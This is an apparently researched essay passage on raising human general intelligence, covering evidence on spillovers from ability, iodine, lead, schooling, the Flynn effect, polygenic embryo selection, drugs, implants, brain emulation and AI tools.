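Some able people lack the opportunity to make discoveries. In Finland, a high IQ raised a person's chance of becoming an inventor more if their father was rich, even though university was free. Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that closing the gap for all poorer countries would raise the contestants' total publications by 10% and citations by 17%. A society can therefore gain some discoveries by giving scholarships to able people it now neglects, without making anyone more intelligent.

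### Whether discoveries benefit anyone else

None of these studies directly measures benefit to other people. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using an invention, and a mathematics paper may never have a practical use. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites an estimate that about 100 scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin, the measles vaccine and chlorinated water. This total measures the scientists' contribution only if nobody else would have made the same discoveries. If another laboratory would have produced the same vaccine three years later, the first scientist's contribution is the lives saved in those three years, which can still be an enormous number.

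Economists have looked for a more direct measure by studying what happens after a leading scientist dies. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover, which suggests that the stars had been making their colleagues more productive. But Azoulay and other colleagues later studied a larger group and found that scientists who had never worked with a star published about 8% more in the star's field after the star died. A dominant scientist may therefore help collaborators while keeping newcomers out of the field.

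Able people also compete for jobs. After the collapse of the Soviet Union, many talented Russian mathematicians moved to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that the newcomers displaced American mathematicians, because the number of university posts hardly grew. This displacement matters less for the common good if the newcomers do better work, but it means that adding up individual careers exaggerates the total gain. If enhancement doubled the number of people able to do research and funding stayed the same, many of those people would have to do other work.

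### Private and national returns to cognitive skill

If intelligent people benefit those around them, a country should gain more from high average intelligence than each person gains from their own. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that the data show this. One extra IQ point is associated with roughly 1% higher wages within a country, while one extra point of average IQ is associated with roughly 6% higher income per person across countries. Jones's explanations include more saving, better cooperation, better-informed voters and the higher productivity of teams whose members all make few mistakes.

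A simple model expresses the idea:

ln(income*ᵢ*) = *a* + 0.01 × IQ*ᵢ* + 0.05 × average IQ

The first coefficient is the private return to a person's own ability, and the second is the spillover from everyone else's. Suppose the average income is $20,000 and one person in a country of 10 million gains 5 IQ points. That person earns about $1,000 more a year, and everyone else together gains about $5,000, or a twentieth of a cent each. But if all 10 million people gained 5 points, average income would rise to about $27,000, and around $6,000 of the $7,000 increase would come from other people's ability. Such a spillover would strongly support Allen Buchanan's claim that enhancement benefits people other than the enhanced.

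Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann use international school tests in mathematics and science instead of IQ data. In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012), they compared 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, controlling for income in 1960 and years of schooling. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher, measured across individual students, grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Over 40 years, that would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise be. With colleagues, they later estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in numeracy is associated with 18% higher wages for an individual worker, so their figures also suggest a large gap between the returns to a worker and the returns to a country.

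It is much less certain that the gap represents spillovers. Many of the national IQ figures come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), which has test data for only 81 countries and estimates more than 100 others from neighbouring countries. Some of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010) reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 82 on British norms, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. The scores may also not measure the same ability where children have little experience of tests. School tests use better samples, though mainly from richer countries.

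Wealth also raises scores, through food, health care and schools. *Consider raising IQ to do good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a correlation of 0.82 between national IQ and income per person, and acknowledges that causation may run both ways. Hanushek and Woessmann's measure has a related problem because it averages tests from different times, some taken after much of the growth had happened. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) compared scores from one period with growth in the next and found a much weaker relationship.

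Institutions affect both test scores and incomes. China's economy began to grow much faster after its government allowed markets in the late 1970s, without any sudden rise in its people's intelligence. A country with secure property rights and honest officials is likely to have both good schools and high wages, so researchers using a regression can easily mistake the effects of good government for a benefit of living among more intelligent people.

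Research on immigrants only partly separates these explanations. *IQ in the Production Function* (Jones and Schneider, 2010) found that immigrants to the United States earned about 1% more for each extra point of average IQ in their country of origin. This is close to the private return, so the scores seem to measure something about the workers themselves. The other 5% depends on something workers leave behind when they emigrate. That could be able neighbours, as Jones thinks, but it could also be the country's courts, ports and machinery. The national figures are therefore compatible with either large spillovers or almost none.

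### Iodine, lead and schooling

Better evidence would come from raising people's ability and observing what follows. Governments have done this several times, usually for other reasons.

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a fetus's brain needs to develop. American salt makers began adding iodine in 1924 to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) compared men born before and after the change, in places with little iodine in the soil and water and in places with plenty. They had no individual test scores, so they used army records from the Second World War, when recruits who did better on the entrance test were more likely to join the air forces. From these assignments they inferred a gain of about 15 IQ points for the quarter of the population that had been most deficient. They also found that iodised salt, one of the cheapest known ways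 of raising intelligence, increased deaths from thyroid disease, mostly among older people whose bodies had adapted to a shortage.

*When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu et al., 2020) estimates that access to iodised salt before birth raised incomes by 11%, with most of the effect among young women. This benefits the people whose brains developed better, and the estimate can't separate out any gain to their neighbours.

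Trials that report results for each test separately give some idea of which abilities iodine improves. Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) gave iodised oil or a placebo to 310 iodine-deficient Albanian children aged 10 to 12. After 24 weeks, the treated children did better on four of seven tests, including one of abstract reasoning. In New Zealand, Gordon and colleagues (2009) gave mildly deficient children daily iodine tablets for 28 weeks and found improvement on two of four tests, both involving reasoning. Gains in reasoning are consistent with a rise in g, but the children didn't clearly improve on most of the other tests.

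The evidence on lead concerns preventing a loss of intelligence. Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. After adjusting for the mother's IQ and the quality of the home, they estimated that IQ fell by 6.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre. More than half of the loss occurred below 10 micrograms, a level doctors once regarded as acceptable. These were full IQ scores, which average many kinds of task, so the damage appears fairly general. Removing lead from petrol therefore probably raised average ability in many countries. Treating children after exposure is much less effective. In a trial with 780 American children, a drug lowered the lead in their blood but didn't improve their test scores. Lead may also weaken self-control, so even if removing it reduced crime, higher intelligence may not be the reason.

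Schooling is the only one of these measures that raises scores in children who are already healthy. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year of school. Some of the studies used changes in the school-leaving age, which make children stay on regardless of ability, so the gain does not come only from cleverer children choosing more school.

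It is less clear that schooling raises g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who took a mental test at age 11 and a set of tests at about 70. The results were most consistent with education improving particular skills directly, without changing g. Research cited by Aghion and colleagues found that a major school reform in Finland raised conscripts' verbal scores but not their visuospatial scores.

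Researchers have also studied whether one person's schooling benefits others. Acemoglu and Angrist (2000) used American compulsory schooling laws and found little sign that people earn more when others in their state have spent longer at school. Moretti (2004) found that when the share of graduates in a city's workforce rises by one percentage point, the wages of people who never finished high school rise by 1.9%. These results could both be right if people benefit much more from having extra graduates in their city than from teenagers staying at school for another year. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2022) used data on 1.45 million Finns, with distance to the nearest university as a source of chance differences in who took a master's degree. It found that a parent's degree greatly increased the child's probability of inventing. But these are benefits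 of education, and intelligence may account for only some of them.

### The Flynn effect

Average IQ scores rose by roughly 30 points over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If test scores measured general intelligence perfectly, whole populations would already have become much more intelligent, and historians could study the effects on social welfare.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, partly because people's reasoning has improved. Modern schools and jobs train people to think in abstract categories and consider hypothetical cases. Pinker suggests that the same habits help people see a quarrel from the other side and apply moral rules to strangers. *Consider raising IQ to do good* uses his argument as a reason to expect higher IQs to reduce violence.

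In *The Relationship Between Intelligence and World Problems*, a preface written with Andrew Conway and Diane Halpern, Sternberg notes that the average person's IQ score would now count as gifted by the standards of a century ago. Yet people still start wars, warm the climate and respond badly to pandemics, and he suspects that higher IQs may have made some of these problems worse. In *Adaptive Intelligence*, he illustrates this with farmers who share a pasture. A clever farmer gets fatter cattle by grazing more than his fair share, but the others copy him, the grass runs out, and they all end up worse off. Sternberg concludes that IQ matters much less than the ability to adapt to real problems, including problems that will fall on future generations.

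The historical record fits neither reading well. Scores were already rising during the two world wars, and they kept rising while the American murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980. Pinker can reply that other causes temporarily outweighed better reasoning, which may be true but makes his claim hard to test. Sternberg's list omits problems that people solved. Vaccination eradicated smallpox by 1980, and the share of children who die before age five has fallen from roughly one in five in 1950 to fewer than one in 25. Schooling, wealth, nutrition, medicine and government all changed along with the scores, so to know whether higher scores helped, both Pinker and Sternberg would need to compare the present with a world that had the same technology and population but the scores of 1900.

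It is also uncertain how much general intelligence (g) rose. Taken literally, a 30-point gain means that the average person in 1900 would score about 70 today, a level at which many people need help with daily life. Flynn found this absurd. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), who combined results from almost four million people, found that scores on abstract reasoning rose about twice as fast as scores on vocabulary and general knowledge. Wicherts and colleagues (2004) compared generations on several test batteries and concluded that the gains were not only in g, because people with equal g but from different generations would score differently on some of the tests. If g rose by only a few points, Sternberg can't fairly object that a 30-point gain failed to solve the world's problems, and Pinker has to credit the decline in violence to a particular style of thinking that schools can teach.

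### Where the evidence stops

The Finnish figures allow a rough estimate of how strong amplification might affect invention. Men in the comparison group had IQs of about 92 to 96, and men in the top 5% had at least 125, a difference of 30 points or more. If IQ caused the whole difference in inventing, raising 1,000 men from the lower group to the higher one would produce about 35 more inventors. That would more than double the number of inventors among them, though over 900 would still invent nothing. The estimate assumes that men who gained their ability through treatment would behave like men who grew up with it, and would have had the same education and encouragement. Nobody has tested this, because no one has yet raised the general intelligence of healthy adults by anything close to 30 points.

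There are no people to study above the present human range. The most able cohort in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, the top 1 in 10,000, corresponds to an IQ of about 156 or higher on a normal curve. Achievement was still rising with ability at that level, which is a reason to expect further gains beyond it. But research also needs experiments, money and colleagues who understand the work, and a shortage of any of these could limit progress. Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that researchers' productivity is falling sharply in many industries as new ideas become harder to find. This could mean that the remaining problems need minds better than any that now exist, or that even such minds would make slow progress on them. We can't determine which would be true at an IQ of 190 from research on people with IQs up to about 160.

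## How could general intelligence be raised, and by how much?

### The evolutionary objection

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect that raising general intelligence will be hard. If a simple change to the brain would have made our ancestors more intelligent without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it long ago. Advocates of enhancement call this Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, who becomes more intelligent after surgery but later loses that intelligence.

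A pill might raise intelligence by raising the level of one chemical messenger in the brain. Genes already control that level, and mutations that raise or lower it keep appearing. If more of the chemical were better overall, people with a mutation that raises it would have left more descendants, and everyone would now have that mutation. A pill that works is therefore likely to have a hidden drawback.

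The law has exceptions, and Bostrom and Ord's points about food, childbirth and what natural selection favours supply some of them. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) adds several more:

- Engineers have materials that evolution lacked, such as metal, wires and radio.
- They can adopt a new design in one step, whereas evolution has to get there through many small changes.
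- They can select more strongly than nature does. Every child has dozens of new mutations, a few of them slightly harmful, and natural selection removes these so slowly that everyone carries many.

Genetic methods mainly use the last exception. They combine gene variants that already exist in able people, so no one has to invent a better brain. A drug that adjusts one chemical has the weakest case. Benson-Tilsen compares the methods in a table, but he calls its entries made-up numbers, so his reasons deserve more weight than his figures.

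### How embryo selection works

A doctor gives a woman hormones to ripen several eggs at once, then collects them. Embryologists fertilise the eggs, wait five or six days, and take a few cells from each embryo still growing. A company reads the DNA in those cells at many places where people commonly differ and calculates a polygenic score for each embryo. The parents choose one embryo to implant and usually freeze the rest.

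The score is a sum:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is the variant's estimated effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Each effect is tiny, so a useful score needs thousands of variants.

The average benefit of choosing the highest-scoring embryo is

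expected gain = *E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

*E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, where *n* is the number of embryos. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. *R*² is the share of the variation in intelligence among unrelated people that the score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between children of the same parents.

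With ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is 1.54. If the score predicts 10% of the variation, 15 × √(0.10/2) is 3.35. The expected gain over implanting one of the ten at random is 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 IQ points.

| Embryos | *R*² = 0.05 | *R*² = 0.10 | *R*² = 0.16 | *R*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
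| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

The gain from selecting the best embryo rises slowly with the number of embryos. Choosing from 100 instead of 10 increases the gain by only about 60%.

Real gains are smaller than the formula suggests. Many embryos fail to implant or miscarry, and the parents then use a lower-scoring one. If each of the ten embryos had an even chance of becoming a baby, the expected gain would fall from 5.2 points to about 3.8. Scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. Parents with high scores tend to pass on helpful variants and also provide homes that favour learning, so part of a score's predictive power among unrelated people comes from the home. That part doesn't help parents choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. In one large study, score differences within families had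 about 80% of the effect expected from data on unrelated people. Multiplying 3.8 by 0.8 leaves a gain of about 3 points.

The outcome for any one child is also very uncertain. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child selected for a gain of 5 points would outscore a randomly chosen sibling about 63% of the time, compared with 50% without selection. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) tested the theory on large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest.

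Published estimates of the benefit differ widely, mainly because they assume different values of *R*². In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from choosing one embryo in ten at 11.5 points. Their figure is among the highest because it in effect assumes a score that predicts half of all variation in intelligence. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates a maximum of 9 points if the score captured everything common variants can predict, and about 3 points with the best score available in 2016. Karavani and colleagues estimated about 2.5 points with the scores they had. Even Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years.

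### What screening companies claim

Several companies now sell polygenic screening of embryos. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), two American companies, Genomic Prediction and Herasight, help parents choose among them by combining each embryo's disease risks into a single index of health or longevity. Herasight also predicts intelligence, and claims to do so far more accurately than public scores. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* reports that the best-known public score for general intelligence predicts about 5% of the variation among adults. Herasight's researchers say theirs predicts 16.4%.

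They tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a British medical database, whom they had left out when building the score. Among unrelated people, the score had a correlation of 0.41 with results on a short reasoning test. Between siblings, the association fell only to 0.36, which is good evidence that the score doesn't merely reflect family prosperity. An association of 0.36 implies that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, before accounting for embryo losses.

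Herasight's researchers then adjusted for errors in the test, which has only 13 questions. People who took it twice got noticeably different scores, with a correlation of 0.61. Luck on the day of the test isn't genetic, so the association with true ability should be stronger than the association with test scores. Dividing 0.355 (the unrounded figure for siblings) by the square root of 0.607 gives 0.46, which implies a gain of about 7 points. The adjustment is reasonable, and an analysis that combined several different tests gave nearly the same result.

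Outsiders can't check the 16.4%, however, because Herasight has kept its method secret. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the results for this reason, but the journal's editors acknowledged the problem and accepted them. The researchers all work for Herasight and own shares in it. They also built a score from public data, which shows that other scores can hold up well within families but doesn't confirm the accuracy of the secret one.

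The geneticist Sasha Gusev had already estimated the limit of any such score by simulating 100,000 families for *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal. He based the limit on a study of siblings in which common variants accounted for 14% of the variation in IQ. Selecting among ten embryos would add 6 IQ points with a perfect score of this kind, and about 3.5 with the public scores available when he wrote. Herasight's result for siblings, before the adjustment for test errors, is just under 13%. If it is genuine, it is close to Gusev's limit and consistent with it.

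Gusev regards a gain of 6 points as very little, and notes that one person's score typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart. A family would therefore struggle to notice the benefit. The comparison matters less for a population, where random errors average out while a real gain remains. Gottfredson calculated that a 5-point rise in the mean would nearly double the size of the top group, but this applies here only if nearly every child came from a selected embryo.

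Nobody has tested adults who grew up from selected embryos. The first known birth after polygenic screening was in 2020, and the parents used the screening to reduce disease risks. *Foretelling the Future* (2025), a review of the field, describes the practice as experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, also finds substantial clinical uncertainty but expects more parents to use the screening.

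The scores also work less well outside the populations they were built from. Herasight built its score from data on people of European ancestry. In a sample of American children, the score's association with ability was about a third weaker among African Americans and 40% weaker among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American group was small.

### How much of the variation is genetic?

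Advocates and sceptics disagree partly about how accurate a polygenic score could ever become. That limit depends on heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a given population that genetic differences explain.

Twin studies give the highest estimates of the heritability of IQ. Identical twins share almost all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If the correlation in IQ is 0.80 for identical twins and 0.45 for fraternal twins, the simplest method is to double the difference, which puts the estimate of heritability at 0.70. Benson-Tilsen relies on a figure of more than 70%.

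Direct studies of DNA give much lower estimates. Common variants explain about 22% of the variation in scores on UK Biobank's short reasoning test. Measurement error probably accounts for part of the gap, since dividing by the test's reliability of 0.61 raises the estimate to 36%. Rare variants, which most genetic scores leave out, probably account for more of it. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability, for example because parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Comparisons of siblings give lower estimates than studies of unrelated people, which suggests that some of the latter count the effects of family circumstances as genetic.

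Whichever of these estimates is right, one round of selection among ten embryos would yield less than half of the 30 points that would count as strong amplification. A perfect score would give 6 points if the true limit is 14%, nearly 10 points if it is 36%, and under 14 points if it is 70%.

### Beyond one round of selection

One round of embryo selection can't take people beyond the human range, because the parents might have conceived the same embryo by chance. Selection only makes that more likely. It raises the expected average IQ of a couple's children by about 5 points, for example from 100 to 105 or from 130 to 135.

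More embryos would help a little. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says the small number of embryos per cycle is an important limit, and he names *in vitro* gametogenesis, growing eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, as a priority. A technician would turn skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, so a couple could have hundreds of embryos. But choosing the best of 1,000 embryos, using a score that predicts 10% of the variation in IQ, would add only about 11 points.

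A much larger gain would require repeated selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos. Each round would produce new combinations of variants and take perhaps a year or less, compared with 25 years for a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten could add as many as 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. These figures again assume a score that predicts half of all variation. With a score that predicts 10%, five rounds would add about 29 points.

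Benson-Tilsen proposes selecting among cells instead of embryos. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and produces eggs and sperm. If technicians could start it in the laboratory and keep the resulting cells growing, they could select the best cells, fuse them and repeat the process. He thinks this could produce a genome with a polygenic score 10 standard deviations above average. He says the score he uses predicts more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which would make its correlation with IQ at least a third. Ten standard deviations of score would then add about 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points. With a public score that predicts 5%, the same selection would add about 34 points.

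Even a gain of 50 points would fall short of his own goal, which is for many people to have an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. For parents of average ability, a 50-point gain would mean a child with an expected IQ of 150, which several million people already have. Reaching 205 would require highly able parents and much more selection, or a far better score.

None of these repeated methods works in humans yet. Japanese researchers have grown mouse eggs from stem cells and bred healthy pups from them. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. After fertilisation, about 9% developed for five or six days, and these embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Each attempt needed a donated egg, so the technique wouldn't by itself provide hundreds of embryos.

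Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is epigenetic. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that help determine which genes are active, and eggs and sperm have different patterns. If a laboratory-made cell has the wrong pattern, the embryo may die or the child may have a serious developmental disorder. Nobody yet knows how to set the whole pattern reliably.

Germline editing would change DNA directly, so parents could give a child helpful variants that neither of them carries. A large gain would require many edits because each variant typically has a small effect. In a study of 1.1 million people, the typical variant linked to education was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling. If each edit added 0.15 IQ points, a gain of 45 points would require 300 successful edits. Scientists would also have to identify which variants affect intelligence. A polygenic score can use a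 variant that has no effect itself, because people usually inherit it along with a nearby one that does, but editing that variant would not raise intelligence.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR also causes damage. When researchers at Columbia University used it to cut one gene in human embryos, the cells failed to repair about half of the cuts, and some lost large parts of a chromosome. Newer editors avoid cutting both strands of DNA, but hundreds of edits would still leave many chances for error. Benson-Tilsen suggests editing stem cells instead of embryos, so that technicians could check the results and discard damaged cells before making an embryo. Anomaly expects that editing many sites at once is still quite a few years away.

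### Side effects and untested genomes

Many genetic variants affect several traits, so selecting for intelligence also changes other traits. In the studies Gusev reviews, variants linked to higher IQ tend to go with more autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21), lower conscientiousness (−0.25) and slightly lower agreeableness (−0.10). He also calculates that choosing among ten embryos by a perfect genetic score for educational attainment could raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4.

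Herasight's researchers looked for such effects in American children aged 9 and 10. Children with higher intelligence scores had fewer symptoms of psychosis and attention disorders, and they did not have more autistic traits. This is encouraging for small gains, but the researchers compared children from different families, and bipolar disorder and schizophrenia usually appear later in life.

Small side effects would grow with the gain in intelligence. Suppose intelligence and conscientiousness were equally heritable and had a genetic correlation of −0.25. If selection raised intelligence by 5 points, a third of a standard deviation, it would lower conscientiousness by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice. If it raised intelligence by 45 points, conscientiousness would fall by three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to about the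 23rd percentile. A company could offset the loss by selecting for both traits, though intelligence would then rise less. But it could only do this for side effects it knew about and could predict.

It is also uncertain what the scores measure. In UK Biobank, Young and colleagues (2022) found that the direct effects of variants on a person's cognitive ability were negatively correlated with the same variants' associations through the parents. Bias in who volunteers for the database may explain part of this, but their simulations of that bias didn't produce as strong a correlation. Gusev takes the negative correlation as a sign that researchers don't yet understand these scores.

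Prediction becomes much less reliable for genomes unlike any that researchers have studied. A polygenic score adds up effects measured in ordinary people, on the assumption that a variant that adds a fifth of a point to an average person will add the same amount to someone who already has thousands of other helpful variants. Simple addition works well within the normal range, but there is no one 10 standard deviations above average to check it against. Brain growth might reach a limit set by blood supply or skull size, or two variants that are helpful separately might do harm together.

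Selective breeding of plants and animals gives reasons for both optimism and caution. Researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896, and the oil content eventually rose from about 5% to over 20%, far beyond anything in the original population. Chickens bred for meat in 2005 grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed at the same age, but fast-growing chickens also suffer from leg and heart problems. The breeders could raise each generation, measure it and correct mistakes. Scientists who ran ten rounds of selection in a laboratory dish could not do this, because none of the intermediate generations would grow up. Waiting to see how moderately enhanced children turned out would be safer, but each step would then take about two decades.

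### Drugs, training and brain stimulation

Adults can already try several other methods, but none has been shown to produce a large gain in general intelligence.

Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, these gains would be about 3 and 2 points, but the trials used particular tests of memory and attention and measured performance only while the drug was active.

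A stimulant may also make people work harder without making them think better. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers difficult puzzles that involved choosing the most valuable set of objects that would fit in a bag. On stimulants, the volunteers spent more time and tried more combinations, but their choices became less efficient. People who had done better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Algernon's law predicts this kind of trade-off.

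Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training. People became better at the trained tasks and similar ones, but their reasoning showed no convincing improvement compared with groups that had done some other activity. Earlier, Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) had reported that practising a demanding memory game improved people's scores on tests of abstract reasoning. Schooling has a much better record than brain training, although it may raise particular skills rather than g.

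Weak electrical currents through the scalp can also affect learning. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) stimulated volunteers as they learned an invented set of number symbols. Stimulating one brain area helped them learn the symbols faster but made them worse at using them automatically, and stimulating another area had the opposite effect. Grover and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results with 150 people aged 65 to 88, whose memory for word lists improved for at least a month after four days of stimulation. But this may be a partial reversal of ageing, so it doesn't show that stimulation could raise a healthy young adult's general intelligence.

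Benson-Tilsen dismisses most of these methods as "weaksauce". He accepts that some could remove an obstacle to clear thinking, but doubts that they could raise the limit of what a person can understand on a good day.

### Gene editing, implants and brain emulation

Greatly raising adults' intelligence would probably require changing the brain itself, for example by editing the genes in its cells. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene editor designed for his rare mutation. But they had to correct only one error, in the liver, which readily takes up particles from the blood. An editor for intelligence would have to get past the barrier that protects the brain, enter billions of cells and make hundreds of changes in each.

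Many of the relevant genes also act before birth or in early childhood, and editing them in an adult can't rebuild a brain that has already developed. Allowing for this, Benson-Tilsen guesses at an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. No trial has tested this in people.

As of late 2026, brain implants mainly help people with paralysis move a cursor, type, control a robotic arm or speak through a computer. Card and colleagues (2024) gave a man with motor neurone disease an implant with 256 electrodes, which detected his attempts to speak and turned them into words with 97.5% accuracy. These devices restore communication by reading out what a patient already intends, but they don't improve the patient's thinking. Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closer to cognitive enhancement when they recorded patterns of activity in the memory areas of epilepsy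 patients and played them back through electrodes. The patients' performance on memory tasks improved by about 35%, but several had poor memories to begin with.

Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to write a program that would do useful thinking for neurons connected to it through an implant. He is more hopeful about using implants to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, either between distant regions of one brain or between two people, because neurons already adapt to one another. He estimates that linking regions of one brain would take more than a million connections to have a large effect, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so surgeons can't safely add more of them. Linking two people might need far fewer connections, but it isn't clear that it would help them solve problems they couldn't solve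 by talking.

He also discusses transplanting at least 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, and using signalling molecules to restore an adult's childhood capacity for learning. Both are speculative. The new neurons might not connect usefully, and an adult brain may have permanently lost some of the connections that childhood learning depends on.

Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy could think faster, and programmers could test improvements on it and undo the ones that failed. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring diagram also isn't enough to make a working copy. Biologists mapped the wiring of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation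 that fully reproduces its behaviour. According to Benson-Tilsen, researchers understand the changes that happen in a neuron within a second much better than the slower ones, which thinking also depends on.

An emulation would also leave the original person no more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen considers emulation the riskiest of the methods he surveys, because errors in the copy could distort its values and because a partial success could speed up the development of AGI.

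### Do AI tools count as enhancement?

Bostrom and Sandberg's broad definition of cognitive enhancement covers computers, and many people now use artificial intelligence for work that once required their own intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (Nyholm, 2023) discusses the 2016 match in which the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. An employee of DeepMind, which made the program, placed the stones for it. He was in a sense able to beat Lee in four games out of five, but it would be strange to conclude that he had become a brilliant Go player.

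The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers hold that a person's mind can extend into objects outside the body, which is one argument for counting such tools. As Nyholm describes it, a person and a tool form one thinking system if both play an active part, if they jointly guide behaviour as a mind normally does, and if removing the tool makes the system less capable. A mathematician who works through a proof with an AI system, questions its steps and redirects it could meet all three conditions. The DeepMind employee fits them poorly, because he contributed almost nothing to the choice of moves.

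Nyholm also considers the weaker claim that AI tools let people *behave as if* they were more intelligent. For example, a student with a language model can hand in a better essay without understanding the subject any better. Nyholm suggests that a group of people and machines may sometimes be enhanced as a whole, even if no member has become more able.

A practical way to separate these cases is to test people without the tool. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without chatbots. A version designed to give hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. The ordinary chatbot improved students' work while they had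 it but reduced what they learned, which is one of Nyholm's worries about heavy reliance on AI.

AI tools usually don't count as enhancing general intelligence, because psychologists measure g by what people can do themselves across many kinds of problems. If someone copies a chatbot's answers on an IQ test, the score reflects the chatbot's ability. For the common good, it may not matter who or what did the thinking, since a vaccine designed with an AI system saves as many lives as one designed without it. But people still need to be able to recognise a tool's wrong answers, or they can pass its mistakes on to others.

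## Do more intelligent people act more morally?

Whichever method raised general intelligence, the common good would benefit only if enough of the added ability went to good ends. Some advocates expect this because they think clever people tend to behave better. That expectation can rest on three different claims. Imagine a factory manager who discovers that a chemical is leaking into the ground:

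- *Insight*: intelligence helps people see what is right. A cleverer manager is more likely to realise that the chemical will reach a village's wells.
- *Motivation*: intelligence makes people want to do what is right. A cleverer manager would care more about the villagers.
- *Capability*: intelligence makes people better at getting whatever they want. A cleverer manager would be better at stopping the leak, and also better at hiding it.

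Few people dispute that intelligence makes people more capable. If that were its only effect, enhancement would increase people's power to help and to harm. Greater insight would make well-meaning people more useful, but it wouldn't change anyone who didn't care about others. The hope that intelligence makes people morally better depends mainly on whether it also motivates them to act well, and philosophers disagree about whether reasoning alone can supply that motivation.

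### The orthogonality thesis

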